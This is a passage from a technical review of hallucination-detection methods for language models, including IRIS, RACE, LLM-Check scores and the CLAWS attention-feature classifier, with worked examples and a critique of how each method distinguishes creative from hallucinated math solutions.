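- Given a detector, one can identify $K$ by elimination. A candidate that lacks one of the revealed statements can't be $K$. This leaves candidates that contain all of $K$ and more, which no true statement will ever contradict. To eliminate these, one pretends that each candidate is the output of a language model and runs the detector on it. The detector eventually reports that the candidates that are too large hallucinate. The answer is the first candidate on the list that passes both tests.

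Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when identification is possible. Each candidate must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that isn't contained in any strictly smaller candidate. In the example above, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is also contained in a candidate that lacks some other number.

Karbasi and colleagues wrongly claim that detection is impossible if the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number $i$ alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of $i$, because any candidate that contains $i$ also contains every multiple of $i$. Their theorem doesn't depend on this example.

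With negative examples, the problem becomes easy. If the adversary must label every statement true or false, the detector only needs to check whether the model can output any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, the adversary will label one of its false statements after finitely many steps. This works for every countable list of candidates.

### What the theorem implies for white-box detectors

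The theorem doesn't rule out a white-box detector that needs no labels. In the game, a language model is just a set of possible outputs, without token probabilities, hidden states or attention. If a model's hidden states differed between true and false statements, a detector could use information the game doesn't include. It would still need a way to tell which states go with true statements and which with false ones, but the theorem doesn't show that this requires labelled errors.

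The detector in the game also has a different task from CLAWS, since it decides whether a model ever hallucinates, while CLAWS classifies one solution at a time. For a single statement, success in the limit is trivial even without negative examples, because a detector can call the statement false until it appears among the true ones. This rule is eventually right about every statement, but it is useless in practice, and it would call solution B false until somebody published it.

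Mathematics is also a special case because people know the rules for a valid argument. Someone with a proof checker doesn't need to guess $K$ from examples. The theorem applies to detectors that have to learn what is correct, such as CLAWS, but not to Lean.

The positive result also doesn't guarantee that labels will work, because it assumes that every label is right and that every statement eventually receives one. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a reliable detector needs and what happens if some of them are mislabeled. Both questions apply to CLAWS, whose labels are limited in number and come from fallible evaluators.

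Researchers sometimes overstate this kind of result. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues justify training their detector on labelled answers by citing work they say shows that detection "is not possible without both positive and negative examples". If they mean this theorem, as seems likely, they leave out that it holds only for some lists of candidates and doesn't cover internal states.

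Their experiments are better evidence that labels help, though not for every model tested. They compared predictive entropy, a score based on token probabilities, with detectors trained on labelled hidden states or attention-head outputs. The tests used two sets of factual questions and one reasoning task. When the model always picked its most probable token, the best trained detector had an AUROC 8 to 11 points higher than predictive entropy for four of the five language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most recent of the five, predictive entropy scored 69.7% and the best trained detector 69.0%.

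### IRIS: a model's confidence as the label

One way to train a detector without knowing which statements are true is to use the model's own opinion. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, do this with a method called IRIS:

1. Prompt a language model to check a statement step by step and to express its confidence that the statement is true as a number between 0 and 1.
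2. Save this number as a "pseudolabel", a stand-in for the unknown true label.
3. Save the model's hidden state at the last token of its response.
4. Repeat this for many statements and train a small neural network to predict the pseudolabel from the hidden state.
5. For a new statement, run the same check and let the network classify the resulting hidden state.

The pseudolabels are sometimes wrong, so the training procedure doesn't trust them completely. The network's target for statement $i$ is a mixture

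$$t_i = \beta \tilde{y}_i + (1-\beta)\hat{y}_i,$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the pseudolabel, $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's current prediction and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. For example, if the model is 90% confident in a statement, the network currently predicts 30% and $\beta$ is 0.8, then the target is 78%. An additional term in the training objective penalizes the network for being too sure of targets that may be wrong.

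Srey and colleagues tested IRIS with Llama-3.1-8B on three collections of statements. True-False contains simple facts about subjects such as animals and cities, HaluEval2 contains ChatGPT's responses to difficult questions, and HELM contains continuations of Wikipedia articles by six language models. The table gives the average accuracy:

| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
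| Best other method without labels | 87.5% | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| IRIS | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Same network trained on true labels | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Asking GPT-4o directly | 91.0% | 75.6% | 69.6% |

IRIS beat the best label-free alternative by 2.8 to 6.3 percentage points. The third row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same hidden states as IRIS and differs only in using true labels. IRIS scored less than 1 point below it on the simple facts but more than 9 points below it on the Wikipedia continuations. Pseudolabels seem to be a good substitute for true labels on subjects the model has learned, and a much poorer one on subjects it hasn't.

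A network can be more accurate than the confidence figures it learned from. With a model of only 0.5 billion parameters, IRIS was 12% more accurate than using the stated confidence directly. If a model's mistakes are scattered, they partly cancel out over many statements, and the network can learn the underlying pattern. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, so if the model always gives high confidence to a certain false rule, the network learns to accept that rule.

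Whether IRIS works without labels at any stage depends on what counts as a label. Its training data doesn't specify which statements are true, but it does learn from a language model's verdicts, as CLAWS does. The main difference is that CLAWS uses verdicts from two larger models, while IRIS uses verdicts from the same model whose hidden states it reads.

### RACE: contradictions between samples

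Other detectors avoid verdicts by sampling several responses and looking for disagreement. Most compare only the final answers. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also compares the reasoning, because different and partly invented arguments can lead to the same answer. In one of its examples, three of four responses answer "New York City", but their arguments conflict and contain false claims.

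Their method, RACE, first generates a main response in which the model always picks the most probable token, and then samples five more with some randomness. A second language model, the extractor, reduces the reasoning in each response to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four scores, where a higher total means that the main answer is more likely to be hallucinated:

- Reasoning consistency measures how strongly the steps of the main response contradict the reasoning in the samples.
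- Answer uncertainty measures how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning.
- Alignment measures how uncertain a model is about the sampled answers after reading the main reasoning.
- Coherence is the share of names and other entities in the full reasoning that are missing from the extracted steps, which suggests how much the model speculated.

For reasoning consistency, let $\delta_{ij}$ be the probability that sample $i$ contradicts step $j$ of the main response, as estimated by a small model trained to recognize contradictions between sentences. With $N$ samples, the score is

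$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} w_j\,\delta_{ij},$$

where the weight $w_j$ is larger for steps that receive more attention from the answer.

RACE doesn't need hallucination labels, but it does use correct answers as labels when training its extractor. Wang and colleagues generated summaries of reasoning for questions with known answers, then trained the extractor only on summaries from which a language model could derive the correct answer.

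Across four sets of factual questions and eight combinations of model and response style, RACE had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 cases, with values between 71% and 91%. Reasoning consistency was the most useful of its four scores. For a 14-billion-parameter model on one dataset, that score alone reached 79.8%, about the same as all four together (79.7%), while answer uncertainty alone reached 76.2%. Comparing the full reasoning without the extractor usually made a good answer-based detector worse.

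These results don't show whether RACE can detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer, which was part of the reason for developing it. In the tests, a language model compared each answer with the known correct one, so an answer that was right by luck counted as not hallucinated. A detector that flagged the "New York City" response for its false claims would get a lower score if New York City was correct.

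### Rare but correct methods

Neither team tested its detector on new solutions to mathematical problems, but the way the methods work suggests how they would handle solutions B and D.

Agreement between samples is a poor way to judge unusual methods. If a model lifts the exponent in five of 100 attempts, as in the earlier example, and a detector draws five samples, there is a 77% chance that none of them uses solution B's method. A detector that required the samples to match a solution's method would then flag B as well as D, while one that compared only the answers would accept both, since both reach 32.

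RACE falls somewhere in between, because it penalizes contradictions instead of differences. B counts the factors of 2 with a lemma and the samples count them by factoring, but both find five, so they don't contradict each other and B could pass. But D could also pass, because its rule gives five factors too and doesn't contradict any step of the factoring solutions.

RACE would do worse on a problem that the model usually gets wrong. If most samples misapplied the formula for odd primes and answered 8, as solution C does, B's steps would contradict those samples and its reasoning wouldn't lead to their answer. Two of the four scores would count against B, while C would look consistent.

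IRIS has a better chance in principle because it evaluates each statement separately, regardless of how often the model would have written it. A model that rarely uses the lifting-the-exponent lemma may still be able to follow it in a given solution and assign B high confidence. It might also test D's rule on another pair of numbers and find that it fails. But Srey and colleagues designed IRIS mainly for single factual statements, and a solution contains many steps, any one of which could be wrong. IRIS also has no measure of novelty, so it would need a separate comparison with the references to distinguish B from A.

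The greater difficulty is that a model checking its own work may repeat the mistake it made while writing. If DeepSeek-Math has wrongly learned to apply the formula for odd primes to 2, it will write solution C and then approve it. Labels from o4-mini and Gemini, though flawed, have an advantage over pseudolabels because they can add mathematical knowledge that a model with 7 billion parameters doesn't have. Using a stronger model to produce the confidence figures for IRIS would add the same knowledge, but those figures would be labels from an evaluator.

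## What the white-box baselines measure

The five detectors that Kim and colleagues compared with CLAWS each reduce one finished solution to a single number, using quantities the model computes anyway. They don't draw five extra samples for every solution, as RACE does, or have a model check its own statements, as IRIS does. All five appear in *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024), a NeurIPS paper on detecting hallucinations from a single response.

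### Scores from token probabilities

Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the tokens it wrote. If the $n$ tokens of a solution had probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product of those probabilities is 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.83. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if it had chosen each token from 2.83 equally likely ones.

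Solution A should have low perplexity because factoring is routine. Perplexity should rise where B introduces its lemma and D its invented rule, so both should average higher than A, although the routine arithmetic that follows lowers their averages. Lu and colleagues, who tested creativity measures, conclude that perplexity reflects fluency rather than novelty.

Logit entropy also accounts for the tokens the model could have written instead. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $i$. The entropy at that position is $e_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$, and the score is the average of $e_i$ over the solution. Sriramanan and colleagues used the top $k = 50$ tokens, since very improbable ones mostly add noise.

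If the model gives 90% to a token that begins a factoring argument and 10% to one that begins the lemma, the entropy is 0.33 whichever token it writes. The term averaged in the perplexity formula is 0.11 for the first token and 2.30 for the second. Perplexity therefore rises when a solution takes an unlikely turn, while entropy rises when no token is much more likely than the others. D should have high entropy if the model was choosing among several possible rules, and low entropy if it gave a false rule most of the probability. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even entropy corrected for length can miss confident hallucinations.

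An average can also hide a short error in a long solution. Window entropy averages over $w$ consecutive tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

$$\text{window entropy} = \max_{s}\ \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=s}^{s+w-1} e_i.$$

If ten consecutive tokens in a 200-token solution have an entropy of 2 and the rest have 0.1, the average is $(10 \cdot 2 + 190 \cdot 0.1)/200 = 0.195$, slightly less than that of a solution with 0.2 throughout. With a ten-token window, the first solution scores 2 and the second 0.2. With a 50-token window, the first score drops to 0.48, so the choice of $w$ matters.

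This should work well for D, whose only fault is one false rule, but the sentence that introduces B's lemma could produce the same peak. Longer solutions also contain more windows, so their maximum is more likely to be high.

The average and the maximum may be more useful together. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines them into one calibrated score. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the score did better than other methods that use only token probabilities from a single run, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that draw several samples. However, questions with factual answers are very different from contest solutions.

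### Scores from hidden states and attention

The hidden score measures how varied the hidden states are. Put the hidden states of $m$ tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$ measure how far the columns spread in perpendicular directions, and the score is

$$\text{hidden score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i.$$

For two tokens with hidden states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both singular values are 1 and the score is 0. If the second hidden state is $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead, the two point in more similar directions and the score falls to −0.26. Sriramanan and colleagues multiply the sum by 2, which doubles every score but doesn't change the ranking.

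They treat a high score as a sign of hallucination. The rationale is that a model has often seen the truth in training, so its internal state should change in response to a falsehood. That doesn't explain why the change should be an increase in variety. The Yi solution that kept repeating its answer of 16 would probably have a low hidden score, because repeated sentences produce similar hidden states. There is no clear prediction for B and D, since a real lemma and an invented rule both introduce new material.

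The attention score uses only the weight that each token places on itself. If $a_{jj}$ is this weight for token $j$ in one attention head, then

$$\text{attention score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log a_{jj},$$

which Sriramanan and colleagues combine over all the heads in a layer. The formula comes from the determinant of the attention matrix. A token can't attend to later tokens, so everything above the diagonal is zero and the determinant is just the product of the diagonal entries.

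For example, three tokens with self-weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 have a score of −0.69. (The first token always has a weight of 1 because it can attend only to itself.) The score is the same whether the third token's other 75% of attention goes to the problem or to the references. CLAWS, by contrast, depends on where that attention goes.

Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the score with two versions of a text about *The Ballad of Big Al*, a television episode about an Allosaurus. The false version changes the title to *The Song of Big Al*, the animal to a Tyrannosaurus and the Discovery Channel to the National Geographic Channel. The false version scored higher in all three passages (−5.42 against −5.85, −5.62 against −5.91 and −5.83 against −6.60). *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) also treats a higher attention score as a sign of hallucination.

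The pattern doesn't hold on every dataset. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind RACE, measured the share of a token's attention that goes to earlier tokens, which by their formula is 1 minus its self-weight. On news summaries, tokens in hallucinated text attended less to earlier tokens and more to themselves, as in the Big Al example. On a dataset of factual hallucinations, the scores for true and false texts overlapped.

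Length may also affect the score, even though the formula divides by $m$. If every token spread its attention evenly, token $j$ would have a self-weight of $1/j$, and the score would fall from −6.3 at 1,500 tokens to −6.6 at 2,000. That drop is about as large as the smallest difference in the Big Al example. Real attention isn't even, but a long solution may well score lower than a short one simply because it is longer. Sriramanan and colleagues also include the prompt in $m$, and a CLAWS prompt can be longer than the solution.

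### What LLM-Check achieved with two classes

Sriramanan and colleagues designed these scores for a yes-or-no question: does a response contain a hallucination? The scores need no training, and if the original model is closed, an open one can read the finished text and supply the numbers. The table gives the AUROC with Llama-2-7B on three kinds of text:

| Score | 334 responses annotated by people | 500 texts, half with inserted errors | Llama-2-7B's own news summaries |
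|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 53.2% | 74.2% | 53.7% |
| Logit entropy | 53.8% | 74.4% | 54.0% |
| Window entropy | 56.9% | 77.0% | 52.1% |
| Hidden score | 58.4% | 51.4% | 54.1% |
| Attention score | 72.3% | 69.6% | 54.2% |

The attention score did best on the annotated responses. With 334 responses, guessing would score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of cases, so perplexity and logit entropy may have done no better than guessing. The hidden and attention scores had an advantage because Sriramanan and colleagues reported results from whichever of the model's 32 layers did best on the same data, and the attention score varied a lot between layers.

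The three entropy and perplexity scores did best on the inserted errors. Another model had written these errors into existing texts, which probably made them unlikely given the surrounding text. An error that a model makes in its own solution doesn't have this mismatch with the text around it.

The summaries are the closest match to CLAWS because Llama-2-7B was processing its own output. On them, all five scores were only 2 to 4 points better than guessing, which suggests that the scores were weak detectors for this kind of use before anyone applied them to mathematics.

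The results also depended on the type of hallucination. On 120 samples that tested for "invented" content, the category that sounds most like solution D, the hidden score reached 80.5% and the attention score 75.2%. High perplexity indicated errors about relations, while low perplexity indicated errors about entities, so Sriramanan and colleagues suggest using intervals instead of a single threshold.

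None of these tests used contest solutions, which spell out their reasoning step by step. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) found that asking a model to reason in steps makes hallucinations harder for detectors to recognize.

### One number, three classes

Separating two classes by a score takes one threshold, and separating three takes two, which divide the score's range into low, middle and high intervals. Thresholds work well only if each class falls mostly within its own interval. The classes can be in any order, since the order can be determined from the calibration set.

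Here is an invented example with ten solutions per class. The creative class lies between the other two, and each cell gives the number of solutions with that score:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | | | | | | |
| Creative | | | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | | | |
| Hallucinated | | | | | | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

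The best thresholds are between 4 and 5 and between 7 and 8. They put 26 of the 30 solutions in the right class. Now move the creative solutions three places to the right, directly on top of the hallucinated ones, or three places to the left, on top of the typical ones. The best F1 scores become:

| Position of the creative class | Typical | Creative | Hallucinated | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
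| Between the other two | 90% | 80% | 90% | 86.7% |
| On top of hallucinated | 100% | 37.5% | 58.3% | 65.3% |
| On top of typical | 58.3% | 37.5% | 100% | 65.3% |

In the last two rows, the score separates one class perfectly but does not distinguish the other two from each other. Perplexity would produce the second row if B and D were equally improbable, and the third if B were as probable as A.

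A class can also occupy two separate ranges of perplexity. For example, some hallucinated solutions might be confident errors with very low perplexity and others guesses with very high perplexity, with the sound solutions in between. Two thresholds give each class only one range, so they must misclassify one of the hallucinated groups. A decision tree can assign both outer ranges to the same class, and Kim and colleagues also tried tree-based classifiers. But no classifier can separate two classes that have the same distribution.

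Kim and colleagues report that, in the real calibration set, each of the five scores has nearly the same average for every class. That looks worse than any row of the table, because in every row at least one class has a range of scores mostly to itself.

Combining several scores could in principle work where each one fails. Sriramanan and colleagues combined theirs with logistic regression and saw no appreciable gain over the attention score alone, but they used two classes, so their result is weak evidence about three. CLAWS describes each solution with five numbers and every baseline uses one, so a natural competitor would be a classifier that uses all five baseline scores.

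### Why sampling methods were left out

Kim and colleagues excluded three methods that compare several responses to the same prompt, because of the computation they require and their dependence on outside models. SelfCheckGPT checks a response against further samples, Self-Consistency takes a majority vote on the answer, and INSIDE compares hidden states across samples.

On a single graphics processor, Sriramanan and colleagues measured an average of 76 seconds per response for SelfCheckGPT and 98 for INSIDE, compared with 0.2 for the attention score. But Kim and colleagues had already done much of the required computation when they generated 20 solutions per prompt for the calibration set, following SelfCheckGPT's procedure, and three per problem for the main test set. A majority vote and INSIDE also don't need an outside model. A better reason to exclude INSIDE is that it scores a whole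 set of samples at once, so it can't identify one B among several As.

Evidence on how these methods would have done is mixed. In the study of internet standards described earlier, Lu and colleagues also tested detectors on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning:

| Detector | AUROC | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 45.9% | Minutes |
| Logit entropy | 53.1% | Minutes |
| SelfCheckGPT | 71.4% | Hours |
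| Semantic entropy | 85.2% | Days |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. Lu and colleagues warn that methods like this often mistake novel but correct answers for hallucinations, which would be a serious fault here. However, the accuracy they cite comes from questions the model got wrong, so it can't measure how often correct answers were flagged.

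Sriramanan and colleagues found the opposite ranking. SelfCheckGPT, with Llama-2-7B as the judge, had an AUROC of 50.1% on their annotated responses, well below the attention score. The extra samples always came from GPT-3, even when another model had written the original response, which may have put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage. On SelfCheckGPT's own dataset, its average precision was 72.8%, compared with 80.0% for the attention score. SelfCheckGPT did no better than guessing there, since 73% of the sentences in that dataset are hallucinated.

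It is therefore unknown whether CLAWS detects hallucinated solutions better than a simple vote among samples would. Contest problems suit voting because their answers are short and easy to compare. Voting can't measure reasoning or novelty, but it might catch many wrong answers. The test set has three solutions per problem, which would be enough for a first comparison.

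## How attention to parts of the prompt is used to classify solutions

Like the five baselines, CLAWS works from a single solution, but it also measures which parts of the prompt the model attended to. Kim and colleagues suspected that a model that relies mostly on the given instructions may write a different kind of solution from one that relies mostly on its own earlier reasoning.

### Five sections and five features

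CLAWS divides the text into five sections. Four make up the prompt, whose wording comes from Ye, Gu and colleagues: the guideline (five criteria that are the same for every problem), the problem, the references and the one-sentence instruction. The fifth is the response, which is the solution the model writes.

While the model writes a token, each attention head in the last layer spreads its weights over the prompt and the response so far. Let $a_{h,t,i}$ be the weight that head $h$ places on token $i$ at step $t$. With $H$ heads, $T$ steps and a section $U$ that contains $n_U$ tokens, the average weight per token is

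$$m_U = \frac{1}{H\,T\,n_U}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in U} a_{h,t,i}.$$

Response tokens that the model hasn't written yet count as zero. CLAWS then divides each average by the sum of all five:

$$f_U = \frac{m_U}{m_G + m_P + m_S + m_I + m_R},$$

where the letters stand for guideline, problem, reference solutions, instruction and response. The result is five features that add up to 1.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The third column gives each section's share of all the attention, averaged over heads and steps:

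| Section | Tokens | Share of attention | Average per token | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 200 | 30% | 0.00150 | 0.196 |
| Problem | 50 | 10% | 0.00200 | 0.261 |
| References | 400 | 20% | 0.00050 | 0.065 |
| Instruction | 20 | 5% | 0.00250 | 0.326 |
| Response | 300 | 35% | 0.00117 | 0.152 |

Each feature measures how much attention a section receives per token, compared with the other sections. In the example, the references receive four times as much attention as the instruction, but the instruction's feature is five times as large because the instruction is so short. Kim and colleagues' conference slides describe the features as each section's relative contribution to the model's reasoning pattern, which is easy to misread as its share of attention.

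Dividing by length is reasonable, since otherwise a 400-token section would nearly always outrank a 20-token one. The division corrects for length if the model spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, because doubling a section then roughly doubles its share. But it penalizes longer sections when attention concentrates on a few tokens. If a head attends mostly to the 13 and the 11 in the problem, adding a sentence of background would roughly halve the problem's average, even though the head still attends to the same two numbers.

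Response length matters in the same way. If the response in the example had 600 tokens instead of 300 and all the shares stayed the same, its feature would fall from 0.152 to 0.082. The other four features would rise to 0.212 for the guideline, 0.282 for the problem, 0.071 for the references and 0.353 for the instruction.

Attention shares in real models probably change with response length, because a longer response has more tokens to attend to. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the response's share would rise from 17% to 29% and its feature would hardly change, from 0.105 to 0.101. Real models presumably fall between constant shares and even attention, and where they fall determines how much a CLAWS feature depends on length.

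Averaging over all the steps can also hide a short error, as it does with logit entropy. If the guideline's share doubled from 30% to 60% only for the 20 tokens that state D's invented rule, its average over 300 tokens would be 32%. CLAWS is therefore better suited to detecting a way of writing that persists throughout a solution than a single bad step.

### From five features to a class

In the version of CLAWS that Kim and colleagues emphasize, a small neural network called an encoder turns the five features into three numbers, one for each class. Its intermediate layers have 16, 8 and 16 units. Each class's centre is the average of the encoder's outputs for the calibration solutions with that label. CLAWS assigns a new solution to the class whose centre is closest to the solution's output in straight-line distance.

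Kim and colleagues describe the encoder as a stack of linear layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. They mention no other operation. If there is none, the whole encoder amounts to a single matrix $M$ and a constant, and the constant cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The distance between a solution with features $\mathbf{f}$ and a class whose average features are $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is then

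$$\lVert M(\mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) \rVert.$$

Such an encoder doesn't discover complicated patterns. It only determines how much each difference between the features counts.

Kim and colleagues don't say whether they trained the encoder. They tried 20 random seeds, which set the network's starting weights, and kept the seed with the best macro F1. If they didn't train it, the weights in $M$ are random, and the only fitting is computing the centres and choosing among the 20 seeds.

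Leaving out the encoder makes it easier to see how the classification works. The centres below are invented, with the creative one exactly halfway between the other two:

| | Guideline | Problem | References | Instruction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated centre | 0.220 | 0.280 | 0.050 | 0.310 | 0.140 |
| Creative centre | 0.200 | 0.265 | 0.060 | 0.325 | 0.150 |
| Typical centre | 0.180 | 0.250 | 0.070 | 0.340 | 0.160 |
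| Example, 300-token response | 0.196 | 0.261 | 0.065 | 0.326 | 0.152 |
| Same shares, 600-token response | 0.212 | 0.282 | 0.071 | 0.353 | 0.082 |

The 300-token solution is 0.040 from the hallucinated centre, 0.008 from the creative one and 0.025 from the typical one, so it is classified as creative. The 600-token solution is 0.075, 0.077 and 0.091 from the same centres, so it is narrowly classified as hallucinated. The model divided its attention between the sections in the same way for both solutions, so the classes differ only because of length.

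When the three centres lie on a line, as in the example, only a solution's position along that line affects its class. CLAWS then amounts to applying two thresholds to one number, which is how Kim and colleagues used perplexity and the other baseline scores. CLAWS would still have an advantage, because it uses the labelled calibration set to decide how to combine five features into that number, while the formula for perplexity is fixed. The real centres may not lie exactly on a line, but the closer they are to one, the closer CLAWS is to thresholding a single number.

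### Which sections the model attends to

Kim and colleagues plotted the average features of each class in the calibration set. For Qwen2.5-Math, hallucinated solutions had relatively high values for the guideline and the problem, while typical solutions had relatively high values for the references, the instruction and the response. Creative solutions fell between the other two classes. The relative importance of the sections varied between models, but all five attended more to the guideline in hallucinated solutions. Kim and colleagues suggest that hallucinations may come from focusing too much on one part of the prompt.

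Part of this pattern makes sense because a typical solution such as A uses the references' own method, so the model would need to attend to them often. The model might also attend to them when writing a solution like D, which could copy its 32 from the references, but many such solutions probably passed the evaluators' check and so aren't in the hallucinated class. The pattern mainly describes solutions like C that reach a wrong answer.

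The result for the guideline is hard to dismiss as chance. If the order of the three classes were random, the hallucinated class would come first in all five models about one time in 243. But the models aren't independent, because they all worked on the same 29 problems, so an odd feature of those problems could affect every model.

Kim and colleagues rescaled the CLAWS features to between 0.1 and 0.9 to make the plots clearer, so the plots don't show how large the differences are. Rescaling can make a tiny gap look wide. They mention this step only for CLAWS, so the plots may exaggerate its advantage over the baselines in separating the classes.

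The creative class may fall in the middle because a model writing a sound new method relies on the references less than usual, but more than when it goes wrong. Labelling errors could produce the same average. The class might include familiar solutions that one evaluator mistakenly judged novel, and unsound solutions whose errors both evaluators missed. If the familiar ones looked like typical solutions and the unsound ones looked like hallucinated solutions, the average would fall in the middle even if no single solution did. Plotting individual solutions would help distinguish these explanations, because a mixture should form two clusters and an intermediate class should form one.

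Attention is also an imperfect measure of which text influenced the model. By the last layer, each token's hidden state contains information from earlier tokens. The instruction comes last in the prompt, so its 20 tokens may carry information about the criteria, the problem and the references. A head that attends to the instruction may therefore be using the references indirectly. The guideline is the exception because it comes first, so its tokens can't contain information from later sections.

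### Changing the layer

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with attention from other layers for two of the models. The table gives the macro F1 for three classes:

| Layer | DeepSeek-Math | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.02% | 42.05% |
| 10 | 45.33% | 42.48% |
| 15 | 44.76% | 43.31% |
| 20 | 45.61% | 42.71% |
| 25 | 44.98% | 43.25% |
| Last (30 or 28) | 46.01% | 43.37% |

The last layer has the highest value for both models, but the values differ by only about 1.3 points across layers, which could be chance in test sets of about 1,400 solutions. Kim and colleagues conclude that CLAWS doesn't rely on a particular layer. Users therefore don't need to tune the choice of layer. In LLM-Check, by contrast, the attention score's results varied a lot between layers.

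The result is less reassuring as evidence about reasoning. Layers perform different computations, and layer 5 has processed the text much less than layer 30. If the features reflected how a model uses the references to build an argument, one might expect some layers to be clearly more informative than others. But the sections have the same lengths in every layer, so features that depended largely on length would produce similar results across layers, as in this table. A difference in attention that runs through the whole model would also produce this pattern, and the test provides no way to distinguish the two explanations.

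### Removing a section

In another test, Kim and colleagues left out one section at a time for DeepSeek-Math. They must have removed features rather than text, since one of the five sections is the response. The table gives macro F1 on the main test set and on the three further sets of contest problems:

| Feature removed | Main test set | AMC | AIME | AHSME and AJHSME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.01% | 40.99% | 38.12% | 37.64% |
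| Guideline | 46.01% | 39.59% | 37.35% | 37.46% |
| Problem | 46.35% | 39.33% | 35.52% | 35.76% |
| References | 39.45% | 39.59% | 36.82% | 37.65% |
| Instruction | 43.87% | 38.16% | 34.80% | 36.02% |
| Response | 45.97% | 40.20% | 34.84% | 34.11% |

CLAWS depends more on attention to the references on the main test set than on the other three. Removing the references lowers the score by 6.6 points on the main set, 1.4 on the AMC and 1.3 on the AIME, and does not lower it on the older school contests. Removing the guideline does not lower the score on the main set. The instruction is the only section whose removal lowers the score by at least 1.5 points on all four sets.

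Removing the guideline feature does no harm, even though hallucinated solutions stand out in all five models by their attention to the guideline. The likely reason is that the five features add up to 1, so any four determine the fifth, and removing one loses no information. In the worked example, the other four features are 0.261, 0.065, 0.326 and 0.152. They add up to 0.804, so the guideline's feature must be 0.196.

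This changes if the four remaining features are rescaled to add up to 1 again. The example's features become 0.324, 0.081, 0.405 and 0.189, and nobody could work out from these how large the guideline's feature had been. Kim and colleagues don't specify whether they rescaled, and the two possibilities support different conclusions:

- If they rescaled, the test measures how much information each section adds. The guideline adds little for DeepSeek-Math, and the references add a lot on one test set out of four.
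- If they didn't rescale, no information was lost in any row, and the changes in performance come from the classifier. Dropping a feature changes the distances to the class centres, and an encoder with four inputs instead of five starts from different random weights.

Kim and colleagues' code on GitHub should show which it was. Either way, the test can't show which sections a model needs to write a creative solution. That would require removing their text from the prompt, generating new solutions and labelling them.

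### Rival explanations

The features could predict the labels for reasons unrelated to how a model reasons. Kim and colleagues didn't test any of the possible explanations below.

Kim and colleagues limited every response to 1,023 tokens. A model that hasn't finished by then usually hasn't given an answer, so the evaluators would probably reject its solution, which would then count as hallucinated. A model that repeats itself, as one did with its answer of 16, would also tend to reach the limit. The hallucinated class may therefore contain many of the longest responses. As the worked example shows, a longer response can raise the guideline's feature without any change in the shares.

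If CLAWS detects hallucinations through response length, counting tokens would work just as well. But length can't be the whole explanation. If the attention shares stayed constant, a longer response would raise all four prompt features, yet Qwen's hallucinated solutions had lower values than its typical ones for the references and the instruction.

**Problem difficulty.** Hard problems produce more wrong answers, and their human solutions are often longer. Suppose that a hard problem has 800 tokens of references instead of 400 and receives a 600-token response, again with the same shares. The features change as follows:

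| | Guideline | Problem | References | Instruction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.196 | 0.261 | 0.065 | 0.326 | 0.152 |
| Hard problem | 0.220 | 0.293 | 0.037 | 0.366 | 0.085 |

In this example, the values for the guideline and the problem rise, while those for the references and the response fall. Kim and colleagues found the same four differences between Qwen's hallucinated and typical solutions, and the example produces them without any change in where the model's attention goes. They also found a fifth difference, in the instruction, but in the example it goes in the opposite direction. Because the numbers are invented, the example shows only that text lengths could produce most of the pattern.

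The calibration set can be used to check whether length explains differences in attention. It has 20 solutions for every prompt, so the guideline, problem, references and instruction have the same length for all 20. If attention to the guideline were higher for hallucinated solutions than for sound solutions to the same prompt, the length of the references couldn't be the reason. Comparing solutions of similar length would also rule out the length of the response.

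Kim and colleagues may have done part of this, because they say their plotted averages are based on 20 generations for the same prompt. It isn't clear whether they then combined all the prompts, as they did for the class centres. If each plot covers a single prompt, it avoids the problem of different references but represents only 20 solutions.

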